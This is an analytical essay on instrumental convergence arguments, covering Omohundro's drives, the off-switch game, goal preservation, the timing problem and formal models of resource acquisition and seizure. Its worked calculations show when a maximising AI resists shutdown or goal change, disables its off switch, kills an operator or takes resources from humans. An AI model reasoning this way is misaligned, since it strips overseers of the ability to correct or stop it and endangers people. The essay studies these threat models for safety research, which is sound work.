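Defenders of the coherence arguments reply that the arguments were about agents already assumed to be goal-directed, meaning roughly that they consistently do whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. They say that nobody meant to derive goals from the theorem. In their view, expected-utility maximisation is the right mathematical model for goal-directed agents, and the arguments were never meant to cover a robot that twitches at random.

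This is a fair reading of Omohundro, since his definition of an intelligent system requires a goal. The twitching robot isn't trying to accomplish anything, so it isn't a counterexample to what he wrote. The robot that wants to be off at midnight is harder to dismiss, because it has a goal and takes the action most likely to achieve it. So even if Omohundro assumes that systems are goal-directed, he still has to exclude perverse goals separately.

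The reply also depends very little on the theorem. In a world without chance, where the chess robot could foresee every consequence of its actions, most of the axioms would no longer matter to its choices because they deal with gambles. The rest require little more than ranking the possible outcomes consistently. The robot would still have the same reason to avoid the off switch, because that reason comes from its goal and from the effect of the switch. The 2016 one-sentence argument doesn't mention expected utility, and the omission doesn't weaken it.

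The reply supports a conditional claim about systems that pursue certain kinds of goal. Omohundro's prediction is about sufficiently advanced systems "of any design", so it also needs a reason to think that such systems will be goal-directed. Some have looked for that reason in coherence itself.

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah on the forum where he published his argument, accepts that every object in the universe maximises some utility function. It argues, however, that if it is a *good idea* to model something as a maximiser, its behaviour will seem goal-directed, at least to the modeller. This distinction is sensible, because the robot's utility function only lets us predict the next twitch by looking it up in the list, so the function adds nothing. "It wins chess games", by contrast, is a short description that predicts good moves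 in positions nobody has seen before. But the theorem guarantees only that a coherent agent has a utility function, and that function could be as useless for prediction as the robot's.

Grace agrees that a coherent system could in principle do anything, but thinks the important question is how likely each behaviour is. Pressure towards coherence could make some behaviour more likely without ruling any out. She also thinks coherence depends on the preferences a system actually has, so a system isn't coherent just because an outsider can invent a utility function that fits its actions. For example, two couples might be sitting in parked cars, one because they like it there and the other because they can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. The second couple will probably settle their argument and drive off.

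Her main example is an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week and can't go to the morning classes. The program may have wanted exactly this series of purchases, in which case it made no mistake. But if it wants the user to have a good membership and more money, and has weighed the two differently from one choice to the next, then by its own standards it has a reason to change.

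Grace guesses that such changes usually leave a system much as it was but with less internal conflict, so few systems would turn themselves into twitching robots. A system that wavers between valuing a red ball at ten blue balls and at fifteen will more likely settle on twelve than adopt the goal of riding a dolphin. It will also waste less effort and so pursue its goals more effectively, much as a company gets more done under one chief executive than under three who take turns and undo each other's work.

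This is a good answer to anyone who thinks Shah has shown that coherence is irrelevant to how AI systems behave. But it doesn't restore the derivation, because the assistant program starts out with preferences about gyms and money, and Grace's argument is about what happens to those preferences afterwards. She expects AI systems that have anything like preferences to start with ordinary ones, about "money and points and clicks". That may well be right, but it is a forecast about how people will build these systems. She grants that the coherence arguments may not apply to a creature that has only a tendency to behave in certain ways. She also grants that nobody knows how strong the pressure towards coherence is, and points out that humans still make inconsistent choices between gambles after hundreds of thousands of years.

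Some of the pressure on a system to change may come from its owner. In another of Grace's examples, a system values a red ball at fifteen blue balls on Tuesdays and at ten on other days. These preferences are coherent, so the system has no reason of its own to change them. But if its owner turns down a red ball at $13 and the system then buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday, together they have wasted money, and the owner has a reason to correct the system.

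The best reason to expect goal-directed AI is probably that developers want systems that get results, and Shah himself thinks people are likely to build such AI. When developers train a system by grading its results, running in circles gets a poor grade. But a system can be useful for reaching goals without pursuing any of its own. A navigation program searches for the fastest route, leaves the driving to someone else, and does nothing to keep itself switched on. Some researchers think more capable planners could work the same way. Others answer that a navigation program works only within the map its makers gave it, while a general planner would have to build its own model of the world. They also argue that a person who carries out a plan too complicated to understand is only an extension of the machine that made it.

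## The derivation of self-protection and goal preservation

Omohundro's deduction about survival applies to systems that, unlike a navigation program, pursue a goal of their own. For his chess robot, the deduction takes only a few lines of arithmetic if we assume that the robot maximises expected utility and that its utility is the number of games it plays. Suppose it expects to play 100 more games if it keeps running, but assigns a 50% chance to its operator shutting it down for good before the first. It can leave the decision to the operator or resist, for instance by barricading the power socket, but resisting takes time away from chess.

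### The shutdown calculation

The robot resists if

EU after resisting − cost of resisting > EU after complying

If the robot complies, it plays 100 games with probability 0.5 and otherwise none, so it expects to play 50. Suppose resisting always works but uses up the time for 5 games. A maximiser then resists, because it can play 95 games. If the barricade uses up the time for 60 games, resisting leaves only 40, so the maximiser complies.

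This calculation assigns no value to survival itself. The chess robot resists shutdown only because it can't play when it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) mentions critics who think that an AI system has no reason to resist shutdown unless somebody programs it to preserve itself, but the calculation shows that they are wrong about this robot. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, one of the paper's four authors, makes the same point about a robot sent out for coffee: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

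But the result also depends on several facts about the robot and its situation, and changing any one of them can reverse it. In each row below, the robot can still play 100 games if it runs undisturbed, and resisting reduces that number by 5 unless the row gives another figure.

| Situation | Games if it complies | Games if it resists | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The basic case | 50 | 95 | Resists |
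| Resisting costs 60 games | 50 | 40 | Complies |
| The robot thinks the chance of shutdown is only 1% | 99 | 95 | Complies |
| Resisting only cuts the chance of shutdown from 50% to 48% | 50 | 47 | Complies |
| The operator will restart it after a repair that costs one game | 99.5 | 95 | Complies |
| A replacement would play 120 games, and games by any machine count | 110 | 95 | Complies |
| A replacement would play 120 games, but only the robot's own games count | 50 | 95 | Resists |

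Suppose resisting always works. Let *p* be the chance of shutdown if the robot complies, V the value of staying on, and W the value of whatever happens if it is off, all according to the robot's own estimates and utility function. The robot resists if it would give up less than *p* × (V − W) by doing so. In the basic case this is 0.5 × (100 − 0) = 50, so the robot will give up anything less than 50 games to stay on. If a replacement would play 120 games and the robot values those games equally, the result is 0.5 × (100 − 120) = −10, and the robot wouldn't resist even if it gave up nothing by resisting. Switching itself off would be even better than complying, because the replacement would then be certain to play its 120 games.

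Only the subtraction and multiplication are certain. The values of *p* and W depend partly on what the robot believes about off switches and operators, and a robot that has never learned what the switch does has no reason to guard it. W also depends on whether the goal counts only the robot's own games or anyone's. "Play as much chess as possible" and "see that as much chess as possible gets played" sound alike but lead to opposite choices in the last two rows.

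Omohundro (2013) takes the argument about downsides to an extreme. He writes that if the robot believes the roboticist will keep trying to unplug it, it will look for a way to stop him permanently, and will become a killer because its utility function gives no negative weight to murder. A robot that counts only games won't count a death against a plan, but killing the roboticist may still leave it with fewer games, for example if his colleagues then cut the power to the building. Whether murder is the best plan depends on how strong the robot is compared with the people around it, and a weak one may do better by complying.

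Omohundro also expects such systems to harden their hardware, keep backups in different places and copy themselves. Copies raise W because the chess continues if one machine stops, and he accepts that losing any one copy then matters less. He thinks each copy will usually still protect itself because it can be surer of its own commitment to the goal than of the others'. If a backup will take over after a shutdown, and the robot gives it an 80% chance of playing the full 100 games and a 20% chance of playing none, W is 80. The robot will then give up at most 0.5 × (100 − 80) = 10 games to stay on, down from 50 without the backup.

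An engineer could also set W directly. Nate Soares and colleagues studied how to adjust a utility function so that an agent allows shutdown but otherwise behaves as before. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the best result Soares's team found was an agent that is indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off. W then equals V, so the robot won't give up any utility to resist shutdown or to keep the switch working.

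### A robot that is unsure of its goal

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues looked for a design in which the robot has a positive reason to leave its off switch alone. Their robot tries to maximise a human's utility but doesn't know exactly what the human wants. It can act immediately, bypassing the human, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or switch it off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same setup as a game in which Nature moves first, drawing the value of the robot's action from a probability distribution. Only the human knows this value.

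Suppose a household robot is about to throw out a pile of old papers. It assigns a 70% probability to its owner being glad, which has a utility of 10, and a 30% probability to her still needing them, which has a utility of −20. Acting at once has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1, and switching itself off has a utility of 0. If the robot waits and the owner never makes a mistake, she lets it go ahead when the utility is 10 and switches it off otherwise. Waiting therefore has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 = 7, so the robot waits and has no incentive to disable the switch.

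The general result is that with a perfectly rational human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives. Writing U for the action's value to the human and E for an expected value, the reason is that

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

On the left, the human picks the better option in each case, while on the right, the robot picks whichever option is better on average. If the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, waiting is strictly better. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the theorem that free information never has a negative expected value, because the robot learns from the human's decision whether the action is worth taking.

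The paper's robot defers to its owner because her decision carries information about the robot's goal. If she pressed the switch at random, the press would carry no such information, and waiting would never beat the better of the other two options. Uncertainty about the goal isn't enough by itself to make an agent defer. An agent that is unsure which of several goals it has can usually just maximise their average, and it will defend its power supply as firmly as any other maximiser.

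The result also depends on how often the owner makes mistakes. If she gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, waiting is worth 7 − 13*e*, so the robot will wait as long as she is wrong less than about 46% of the time. If the robot is instead 99% sure that she will be glad, acting at once is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.1*e*, so an error rate of 2% is enough to make the robot bypass her. And if the robot is certain what the action is worth, any chance of a mistake is a reason not to let her decide.

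Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive the same trade-off for a robot whose belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting over the better alternative, Δ, is

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(correction)

Here π(U) is the probability that the human lets the action go ahead, and π′(U) is the rate at which this probability rises as the action gets better. A correction occurs when the human overrules what the robot would have done on its own. The first term is large when the robot is unsure and the human responds to how good the action is. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if the human overruled it just as often but without regard to the action's value. The second term is larger in the paper's example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows what it is supposed to do and the toddler has little idea, so it would be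 irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch.

The paper also shows a drawback to making robots very unsure. A robot that is less certain than its evidence warrants is less useful, and the loss grows with the number of actions it has to choose from. The paper acknowledges that, in its model, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about the goal. A robot that could learn about the goal in some other way might disable the switch, find out, and then decide for itself whether to go ahead.

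The off-switch game shows that not every maximiser with work left to do will resist shutdown. It doesn't refute the shutdown calculation, because its robot maximises expected utility just as strictly as the chess robot does. Omohundro could reply that making a robot uncertain about its objective is one way of counteracting the drive, and his definition allows for drives to be counteracted.

### Why a maximiser keeps its goal

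Omohundro derives goal preservation in the same way, with a change of goal instead of a shutdown. Suppose an engineer wants to make the chess robot value checkers as much as chess, so that it would split its time equally between them. The robot will play 100 games of chess if it keeps its present goal, or 50 games of chess and 50 of checkers if it accepts the change. The altered robot would count that as 100 games, but the present robot makes the decision and counts only chess. By its count the change loses 50 games, so it will resist if resisting loses fewer than that. In his 2008 talk, Omohundro gives a worse case, in which a malicious arsonist gives a book-loving agent the goal of burning books, and the agent would then work against its old goal.

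The deduction holds only if changing the robot's goal would change what happens. This condition is explicit in the 2016 Omohundro post, where the robot should resist if changing its goal means that it will play less chess. If nobody in the building owns a checkers board, a new fondness for checkers would not reduce how much chess the robot plays, so it has no reason to object. The deduction also depends on the robot judging the future by its current utility function, not the one it would have later.

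Keeping the goal is only a means to achieving it, so it can conflict with other means. If the engineer will shut the robot down unless it accepts checkers, refusing yields no chess and accepting yields 50 games, so the robot accepts. Omohundro gives several similar examples. A system that has become very poor might take payment for adopting a marketer's products as part of its goal. A defeated military system will prefer a change that keeps some of its original goals to complete destruction. A criminal system may agree to value obeying the law if that keeps it out of prison.

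Besides these bargains made under pressure, Omohundro lists three exceptions in the talk. All of them arise because the machine physically stores its utility function.

One exception to goal preservation is a utility function that refers to itself, such as one that is satisfied only while the agent's stored copy of it is set to zero. In another of Omohundro's examples, a robot's goal is to raise the number in the register that records its wins, so it stops playing and increases the number directly. This robot keeps its goal and tampers only with the measurement, though the case might look similar. It still has a reason to resist anyone who wants to give it a different goal, because a robot that no longer cared about the register might stop increasing the number.

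Another exception arises when the utility function takes up a lot of memory. Suppose the chess robot's utility function assigns values to thousands of variants of chess that hardly anybody plays. Deleting those parts would free enough memory for two more games. If the robot has a 1% chance of needing a deleted part, and would lose 50 games if it did, the expected loss is half a game. Deletion therefore has an expected net gain of 1.5 games by the robot's present utility function, so the robot deletes those parts. Omohundro thought this case unlikely to matter much.

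He found the remaining exception more interesting and credited it to Carl Shulman. It arises when an agent gains by committing itself to retaliate. Suppose a rival program can seize some of the chess robot's processors, which would reduce the number of games the robot can play from 100 to 80. Fighting back would reduce it by another 30 and recover nothing. A robot that cares only about chess won't fight back, and a rival that can predict this from its code will take the processors. But the robot can add a term to its utility function that values revenge and let the rival read it. The robot then plays all 100 games if the rival is deterred, but only 50 if it isn't, because the robot really will fight back. The change is worthwhile by the robot's original utility function if the chance of deterring the rival is above 60%.

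Philosophers had discussed such cases before anyone applied them to AI. MacIntosh (1992), in *Preference-Revision and the Paradoxes of Instrumental Rationality*, examined situations in which an agent's preferences affect how other people choose, so that having certain preferences can leave the agent worse off. Omohundro groups this exception with the other "odd cases". That seems too dismissive, because the exception requires only an opponent who can find out what the agent values and who responds to it. Both conditions might be common where AI systems can inspect one another's code.

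In each exception, the agent's present utility function favours the change, so the exceptions don't contradict the claim that an agent maximises expected utility as measured by that function. But they show that keeping a goal is only usually the best way to achieve it, and this "usually" depends on a judgement about which situations the agent will meet.

### The timing problem

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, make the more radical objection that an agent is never irrational, in the relevant sense, for giving up its goal. They distinguish means-rationality, adopting suitable means to an end, from ends-rationality, choosing one's ends for good reasons. Instrumental convergence relies only on means-rationality, because it is supposed to hold whatever an agent's final goals are. They argue that an agent that abandons a goal doesn't thereby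 fail to take a required means to any goal it *has*.

Their example is Ronya, who has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it to her. On Monday night she decides to give up the goal. On Tuesday a friend offers her cake and she declines. She didn't fail to do what her goal required on either day, because on Monday there was no cake to eat and on Tuesday eating cake was no longer her goal.

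The obvious reply is that Ronya made her mistake on Monday night. In a forum discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, one critic develops this reply with another example, adapted from the paper. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows that she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. She doesn't press it, and the wall never gets painted. When she decided not to press the button, she still wanted a blue wall, and keeping that goal was a necessary means to getting one.

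The paper calls this reply the delay objection and answers that means-rationality allows agents to set themselves up to fail at a goal they will no longer have when the failure comes. Means-rationality normally forbids agents to throw away a means they will need later, but the paper makes an exception when the means is the goal itself.

The critic responds that neglecting the means makes someone irrational, whether or not she ever fails. The standard definition supports him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), a person is instrumentally rational insofar as she adopts suitable means to her ends. This definition concerns what she does while she has the end. Someone who tries to pay her rent by spending the rent money on lottery tickets is choosing her means badly even if she wins.

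Southan and colleagues can draw some support from the wide-scope view, on which rationality forbids only the combination of having an end and not taking the necessary means. Someone who intends to catch the early train but hasn't set an alarm can meet this requirement by setting one or by giving up the early train. If both are equally acceptable, dropping a goal never violates the requirement. But the view doesn't clearly help Marian, who has the goal throughout the first day and doesn't press the button.

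For an agent that maximises expected utility, the dispute depends on what its utility function measures. If Ronya's utility falls by 1 each time she turns down cake, abandoning the goal lowers her utility by 1 and keeping it doesn't, so a maximiser keeps it. Southan suggests in the discussion that she could foresee the refusal and treat it as irrelevant, because by then the goal won't be hers. In that case her utility falls only when she turns down cake *while wanting to eat it*, and neither choice lowers it. This is a different utility function, and under it she would, oddly, do better to abandon the goal on Monday if there were any risk that she would still have it on Tuesday but be unable to eat the cake.

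So Omohundro's derivation still holds, despite the timing problem, for an agent whose present utility function covers what happens after its goal changes. The problem is more serious for Bostrom's version, which doesn't assume that agents maximise expected utility. That version needs a separate reason to think that an agent's present goal covers times when the agent may no longer have it.

Other participants thought the argument applied only to short-sighted agents. Suppose two actions would each make ten paperclips, but one would also change the agent's goal to baking cakes. An agent that looks only at the next step has no preference between them, while one that counts the paperclips it will make over its whole life avoids the change. Southan replied that short-sightedness is irrelevant because the paper doesn't predict what any agent will do. He accepted that keeping a goal is usually rational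 and usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it. He claimed only that means-rationality doesn't prohibit giving it up. This concession removes most of the conflict with Omohundro, who wanted to predict behaviour and needs only a tendency for agents to keep their goals.

Much of the remaining disagreement was about what it means to have a goal. One participant argued that a goal has to work like a desire, so someone who tells his boss he has the goal of finishing a report, but has no desire to finish it, is closer to lying than to having a goal. Southan defines a final goal more broadly, as anything an agent pursues for its own sake, and thinks a superintelligent system might pursue such a goal without caring whether it keeps that goal. He adds that a human may have a reason to keep a goal because dropping it could reduce their well-being, but that an AI system may have no well-being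 to lose.

Another participant put the difference in mathematical terms. An agent can add up the value of all future states by the standards it has today, or it can value each state by the standards it will have when that state arrives. Only the first kind of agent has a general reason to protect its goals. The second would want to switch immediately to a goal that is very easy to satisfy. He expected developers to build the first kind, because humans are roughly like that, current AI systems seem to be a little like that, and nobody has a good plan for building very useful systems that aren't. Southan found this plausible but pointed out that it assumes a superintelligent system will resemble the minds we know, whereas instrumental convergence is supposed to hold even for a completely alien one.

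## The derivation of resource acquisition

A chess robot that has secured its power supply and its goal can still win more games if it gets more processors, or money for chess books and tutors. In 2012, Omohundro gave his most precise argument that such a robot will try to get these resources. He described an intelligent system as a device for turning resources into utility. He observed that the utility it can achieve never falls as its resources grow, because it can leave any surplus unused.

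### Why more is never worse

This claim has a two-line proof. Let F(R) be the set of plans an agent can carry out with resources R, and let V(R) be the expected utility of the best plan in that set. Suppose R′ contains everything in R and something more. Then:

1. Every plan in F(R) is also in F(R′), because the agent can carry it out and ignore the extra resources.
2. So V(R′) ≥ V(R), because the best option in a larger set is at least as good as the best option in a smaller one.

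The proof covers the goal of using as few resources as possible, which LessWrong Wiki treats as an exception to the drives. A system with that goal loses nothing if someone gives it a warehouse full of batteries, because it can leave them unused. But since it also gains nothing, it has no reason to look for batteries. The inequality gives an agent a reason to acquire resources only when V(R′) > V(R), and the proof doesn't show when that is the case.

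Omohundro allowed for this. He expected utility to rise more slowly as a system's computing power grows, and to stop rising once the system has enough to work out the best action in every situation.

The inequality also compares having resources with not having them, and leaves out what an agent gives up to get them. Suppose the robot would win 60 games with its one present processor, 70 with two, 75 with three, and 77 with four or more. If it gives up nothing to get processors, it will add three and have no use for more. If it gives up three wins for each one, it ends up with 67 wins if it adds one, 69 if it adds two and 68 if it adds three, so it will add two.

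The first line of the proof also assumes that a plan has the same consequences whether or not the agent holds a surplus. This can fail when other agents are watching. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) notes that exceptions to the usual instrumental goals arise especially where others' actions depend on the agent's goals or other properties. Wealth can be one of those properties. For example, if the operator unplugs any robot that has more than ten processors, a robot with eleven can't carry out the plan it would have followed with ten, unless it gets rid of the extra processor before he notices.

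### The physical premise

Omohundro adds a premise about physics to turn "never worse" into a drive that most systems share. Almost every goal requires computation or physical action, and therefore space, time, matter and free energy. These resources are limited and can't serve two activities at once. In his 2013 post, he also says that more resources usually make better outcomes possible.

The premise extends to goals that seem to have nothing to do with matter. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) recall the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's speculation that a machine trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics, might consume the Earth to build computers that search through proofs more efficiently.

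However, a system that needs some of a resource doesn't necessarily benefit from more. A thermostat needs electricity, but a second power line won't keep the room closer to the right temperature. Omohundro's argument applies most easily to a goal without an upper limit, such as winning as many games as possible. With a limited goal, extra resources may still raise the chance of success, but the possible gain is smaller. If the robot wants to win just one game and already has a 99% chance, more computing power can add at most one percentage point. The robot would therefore turn down any scheme for getting more that carried a 2% risk of being shut down before the game.

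Omohundro also argues that systems will want resources quickly so that they can use them for longer. The first to reach a resource can also keep others from using it, so he expects systems to compete to explore space first. The second reason for haste applies only if there are rivals, whereas the two-line proof works even for an agent alone in the universe.

### A model of an agent among regions

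Benson-Tilsen and Soares, both then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, set out to formalize Omohundro's argument about resources. In their model, the universe consists of separate regions, each in one of a finite number of states. At each time step, the agent chooses an action for every region. A region's next state depends only on its present state and the action the agent takes there.

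The agent also has a pool of resources, which it divides among the regions. The resources it puts into a region determine what it can do there, and its actions may use them up, return them or produce new ones. A resource is anything that makes further actions possible, such as energy, a technology or the equipment for reaching a distant region. The agent can always halt, which requires no resources.

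The agent's utility is a sum with one term for each region:

U(*s*) = U₁(*s*₁) + U₂(*s*₂) + … + Uₙ(*s*ₙ)

Here *s*₁ is the state of the first region when the agent halts, and so on. Utility depends only on these final states, which excludes goals such as matching a list of twitches. The agent follows a plan that gives the highest total utility. Its actions in one region can affect another only through the shared pool of resources.

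The theorems use four terms. An agent is *indifferent* to a region if its utility is the same whatever state that region ends up in. A *cheap lunch* is a series of actions in one region that never returns less than the agent puts in and at some point yields something new. A *free lunch* is a cheap lunch that requires no resources to start. A cheap lunch is *compatible* with a plan if it needs only resources that the plan doesn't use in other regions.

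The paper illustrates a cheap lunch with solar panels, which take energy to build and later return it. The formal definition is stricter, because *every* action must return at least what went into it. The example fits only if building the panels and recovering the energy count as a single step.

Take a robot that makes chess sets and cares only about how many are in its warehouse at the end. It is indifferent to the meadow next door. With its own supplies it can make 60 sets, but with energy from the meadow it can make 80. Applied to this robot, the results are as follows:

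- Lemma 1: If a plan takes no new resources from the meadow, the robot can add a compatible cheap lunch there and do just as well. It never has fewer resources than before, so work in the warehouse can go ahead as planned, and the state of the meadow doesn't affect its utility.
- Theorem 1: If such a cheap lunch is compatible with an optimal plan, then at least one optimal plan takes new resources from the meadow. A free lunch is compatible with every plan, so in that case the result doesn't depend on what the robot values elsewhere.
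- Theorem 2: If the resources from the cheap lunch allow a better result in the warehouse than the robot could achieve without them, then *every* optimal plan takes new resources from the meadow. This is true here, because 80 is more than 60.
- Theorem 3: The same holds for a robot that cares about the meadow, provided that the gain in the warehouse is greater than the difference between the best and worst states of the meadow. If that difference is worth 15 sets, the gain of 20 exceeds it. If it is worth 25, the theorem no longer applies, and the robot may leave the meadow alone.

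Under Theorem 1, the robot might do equally well by ignoring the meadow. Theorem 2 does establish an incentive to acquire resources, but only by assuming that the extra resources make a better result possible. Neither the two-line proof nor the model shows whether they do.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that the theorems are not difficult and will seem trivial to readers who already find Omohundro convincing. The theorems are mainly useful for showing what a critic has to deny. Someone who thinks that an indifferent AI system would leave a region alone must argue that taking anything there would use up at least as much as the system would gain. The theorems don't show how many utility functions meet their conditions. Later work addresses that question by studying power, roughly the ability to achieve many goals.

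### The Bit Universe

The paper's worked example is a toy world in which each region is a row of bits. A bit is 0, 1 or X, where X means permanently disordered. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which turns it into an X and yields one unit of energy. It can use one unit of energy to flip a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0. Its utility is the number of 1s, weighted by how much the agent cares about each region.

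Suppose there are two regions of three bits each and the agent starts with no energy. Region *h* contains 1, 1, 0 and has a weight of zero, so the agent is indifferent to it. The other region contains 0, 0, 0 and has a weight of one. If the agent leaves *h* alone, it has to burn one of the other region's bits to change another, and it gets a utility of 1. If it burns all three bits in *h*, it can change all three 0s in the other region and get a utility of 3. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that whenever the other regions contain at least as many 0s as *h* has bits, every optimal plan burns all of *h* or all but one bit.

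Giving *h* a weight above zero doesn't protect it, because every optimal plan then leaves at most one 0 there and burns the remaining bits or sets them to 1. If people live in *h* and want some other pattern, they will probably lose it. Even a pattern made up entirely of 1s isn't safe, because the agent may burn a 1 in *h* to create one in a region it values more. Whether it does so can depend, for example, on whether there is a spare 0 elsewhere that it could burn with less loss of utility.

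The example makes acquisition unusually attractive because burning a bit always yields energy, nobody resists, and the agent wants as many 1s as its universe can hold. An agent that wanted just a single 1 in the other region could get it without touching *h*.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares nevertheless think that *h* resembles the Earth in having resources that yield a surplus. A square metre of land receives on the order of 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day, and biomass holds on the order of 10⁸ joules more. Because humans have long gained a surplus from these resources, Benson-Tilsen and Soares find it implausible that a powerful system would not find them worth taking. The forum post *But why would the AI kill us?* addresses the same hope that an indifferent AI system might let people live because it has no particular reason to kill them.

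Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that the far greater supply of energy in space wouldn't lead the agent to spare the Earth's, because it can take both. This follows in their model, where the agent acts in every region at once and loses nothing by waiting, so anything that yields a net gain is worth collecting eventually. An agent that was short of time, or cared more about the near future, might leave a poor source like the Earth alone while it worked on richer ones, but people could count on this only for as long as the richer sources lasted.

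### What the model assumes

Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that Omohundro and Bostrom were right, "at least insofar as these simple models apply to reality". Several features of the model limit how far it does:

- The regions are independent. Smoke from the meadow can't drift into the warehouse. The paper concedes that this isn't entirely realistic, because physics doesn't divide the world into regions with sharp boundaries.
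- The agent knows how every region will respond to every action, and it always finds the best plan. The paper compares this to being more or less omniscient.
- Nobody else makes plans. The model can include other agents only if the main agent can predict the results of its actions in the regions they occupy, much as it would predict the behaviour of a machine.
- The agent stands outside the universe it acts on. Nothing in a region can damage it unless someone adds a special rule, so the model represents self-protection only crudely.

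The authors expect that a sufficiently powerful system that only approximates maximisation would also strip a region of resources, if it could work out how. They acknowledge that the model can't be used to predict when a system with limited abilities would start doing this. The theorems therefore describe an agent's incentives under these assumptions, but don't yet predict its behaviour.

The model's lack of opponents matters most for Omohundro's conclusion. Benson-Tilsen and Soares write that agents will tend to "seize" resources, but they define seizing as any action that increases the agent's own pool. No resource in the model has an owner, so the definition doesn't distinguish gathering unclaimed resources from stealing.

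### From acquiring to seizing

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) concludes in a single sentence that an agent will act to increase its resources, "including taking them from other AI agents or from humans". Omohundro's 2013 post lists trade, manipulation, theft, domination and murder as ways to get what others have. In 2012, he wrote that the choice among such methods would depend on how strong the other agent is.

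In *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, Shulman (2010) studied systems that might defeat humanity but couldn't be confident of doing so. He argued that Omohundro's drives are less threatening in such cases than the analysis of very powerful systems suggests. A system with a lower chance of winning is less dangerous and has less reason to fight when it could cooperate.

Let C be the utility the system expects from cooperating, S its utility if it tries to seize resources and succeeds, and L its utility if it tries and fails. If *p* is its chance of success, it prefers to try when

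*p* × S + (1 − *p*) × L > C

which is the same as *p* > (C − L) / (S − L), provided that success is better than failure. The numbers in the following table are invented for illustration and are not Shulman's. They give the number of chess games that the robot expects to play in each case.

| Situation | Cooperates | Seizes and succeeds | Seizes and fails | Tries if its chance of success is above |
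|---|---|---|---|---|
| The basic case | 100 | 1,000 | 0 | 10% |
| People offer it half of what it could seize | 500 | 1,000 | 0 | 50% |
| It has no use for more than 120 games | 100 | 120 | 0 | 83% |
| It could seize enough for a million games | 100 | 1,000,000 | 0 | 0.01% |
| A failed attempt costs it only ten games | 100 | 1,000 | 90 | 1.1% |
| A rival will probably take over if it waits | 5 | 1,000 | 0 | 0.5% |

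The second and third rows correspond to two of Shulman's suggestions for reducing the risk if nobody can make AI systems robustly safe. People could credibly commit to narrowing the gap between what a system gets by cooperating and what it could get by force. They could also build systems whose demands take few resources to satisfy. The commitment has to be credible because C depends on what the *system* expects. If it doesn't expect people to keep their promise of 500 games, the promise won't affect its choice.

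A system that is easy to satisfy can still have a reason to fight. Suppose the robot wants to play exactly 100 games. People promise to let it, but it thinks there is a 2% chance that they will break their word and let it play none. Cooperating gives it an expected 98 games, while a successful seizure gives it 100 and a failed one gives it none, so it will attack if it is more than 98% sure of winning. Modest demands therefore make cooperation much the better choice for a system that might well lose, but offer little protection against one that is almost certain to win.

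Benson-Tilsen and Soares's agent is an extreme case of the latter. It knows what every action will do, so *p* is either 0 or 1, and it never has to weigh the risk of failure. Their result is compatible with Shulman's because the two results describe systems with very different chances of success.

The last row of the table shows how rivals can undermine Shulman's reassurance. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, points out that the longer one system prepares, the more likely another is to move first. Each therefore has an incentive to act when its overall chance of success is highest, even if that chance is slim, rather than wait until it is sure of winning. A weak system might fight because it expects to do even worse by waiting. It might only want enough independence to defend itself against stronger systems, rather than to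 take over the world. Sotala concludes that the point at which a system stops cooperating could vary a great deal with its goals and assets.

Omohundro also expected agents that can't overpower each other to have a peace-seeking drive, because fighting would waste the resources of both. He suggested that an agent could store its free energy in a form that only it has the key to, and delete the key if anyone attacks. A thief would then get nothing, but a trading partner could still buy the energy. In the table's terms, this lowers S until trade is the better option.

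### Cooperation as an instrumental goal

Some critics go further and argue that intelligent agents have reason to cooperate whatever their goals. Benson-Tilsen and Soares discuss two of them. Mark Waser claimed in 2008 that ethics is "an attractor in the space of intelligent behavior", because cooperation, collaboration and trade help with so many goals. J. Storrs Hall argued in 2007 that powerful AI systems would behave ethically to gain from trade.

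Hall relied on comparative advantage, the economic principle that trade can benefit both sides even if one of them is better at everything. Suppose a machine can make either 10 processors or 20 chess boards in an hour, while a person needs ten hours to make a processor and one hour to make a board. The machine gives up two boards for every processor it makes, and the person gives up ten. If they exchange one processor for four boards, the machine spends six minutes making the processor and receives boards that would have taken it twelve minutes to make. The person works four hours to get a processor that would otherwise have taken ten.

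Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) report in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* that Hall used similar reasoning to argue that an AI system shouldn't focus on improving itself in isolation. It would keep up with the rest of society better by doing what it does well and trading for everything else. But he also thought that a community of AI systems trading with one another could improve rapidly and leave humans behind.

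Comparative advantage shows that trading with the person is better for the machine than ignoring her, but not that it is better than taking her boards by force or using her land and energy to run a second machine. Sotala and Yampolskiy raise the second possibility, in which AI systems replace humans with a better trading partner. They note that people already clear forests, and the species that live in them, to build homes.

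Gains from trade may also be too small to live on. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite the economic historian Gregory Clark's account of Britain's working horses, which numbered 3.25 million in 1901 but fewer than two million by 1924, after the internal combustion engine had taken over much of their work. The horses could always have kept their jobs at some wage, but that wage no longer paid for their feed. Even a machine that respects property could harm people by selling them addictive substances or talking them into a series of bad bargains.

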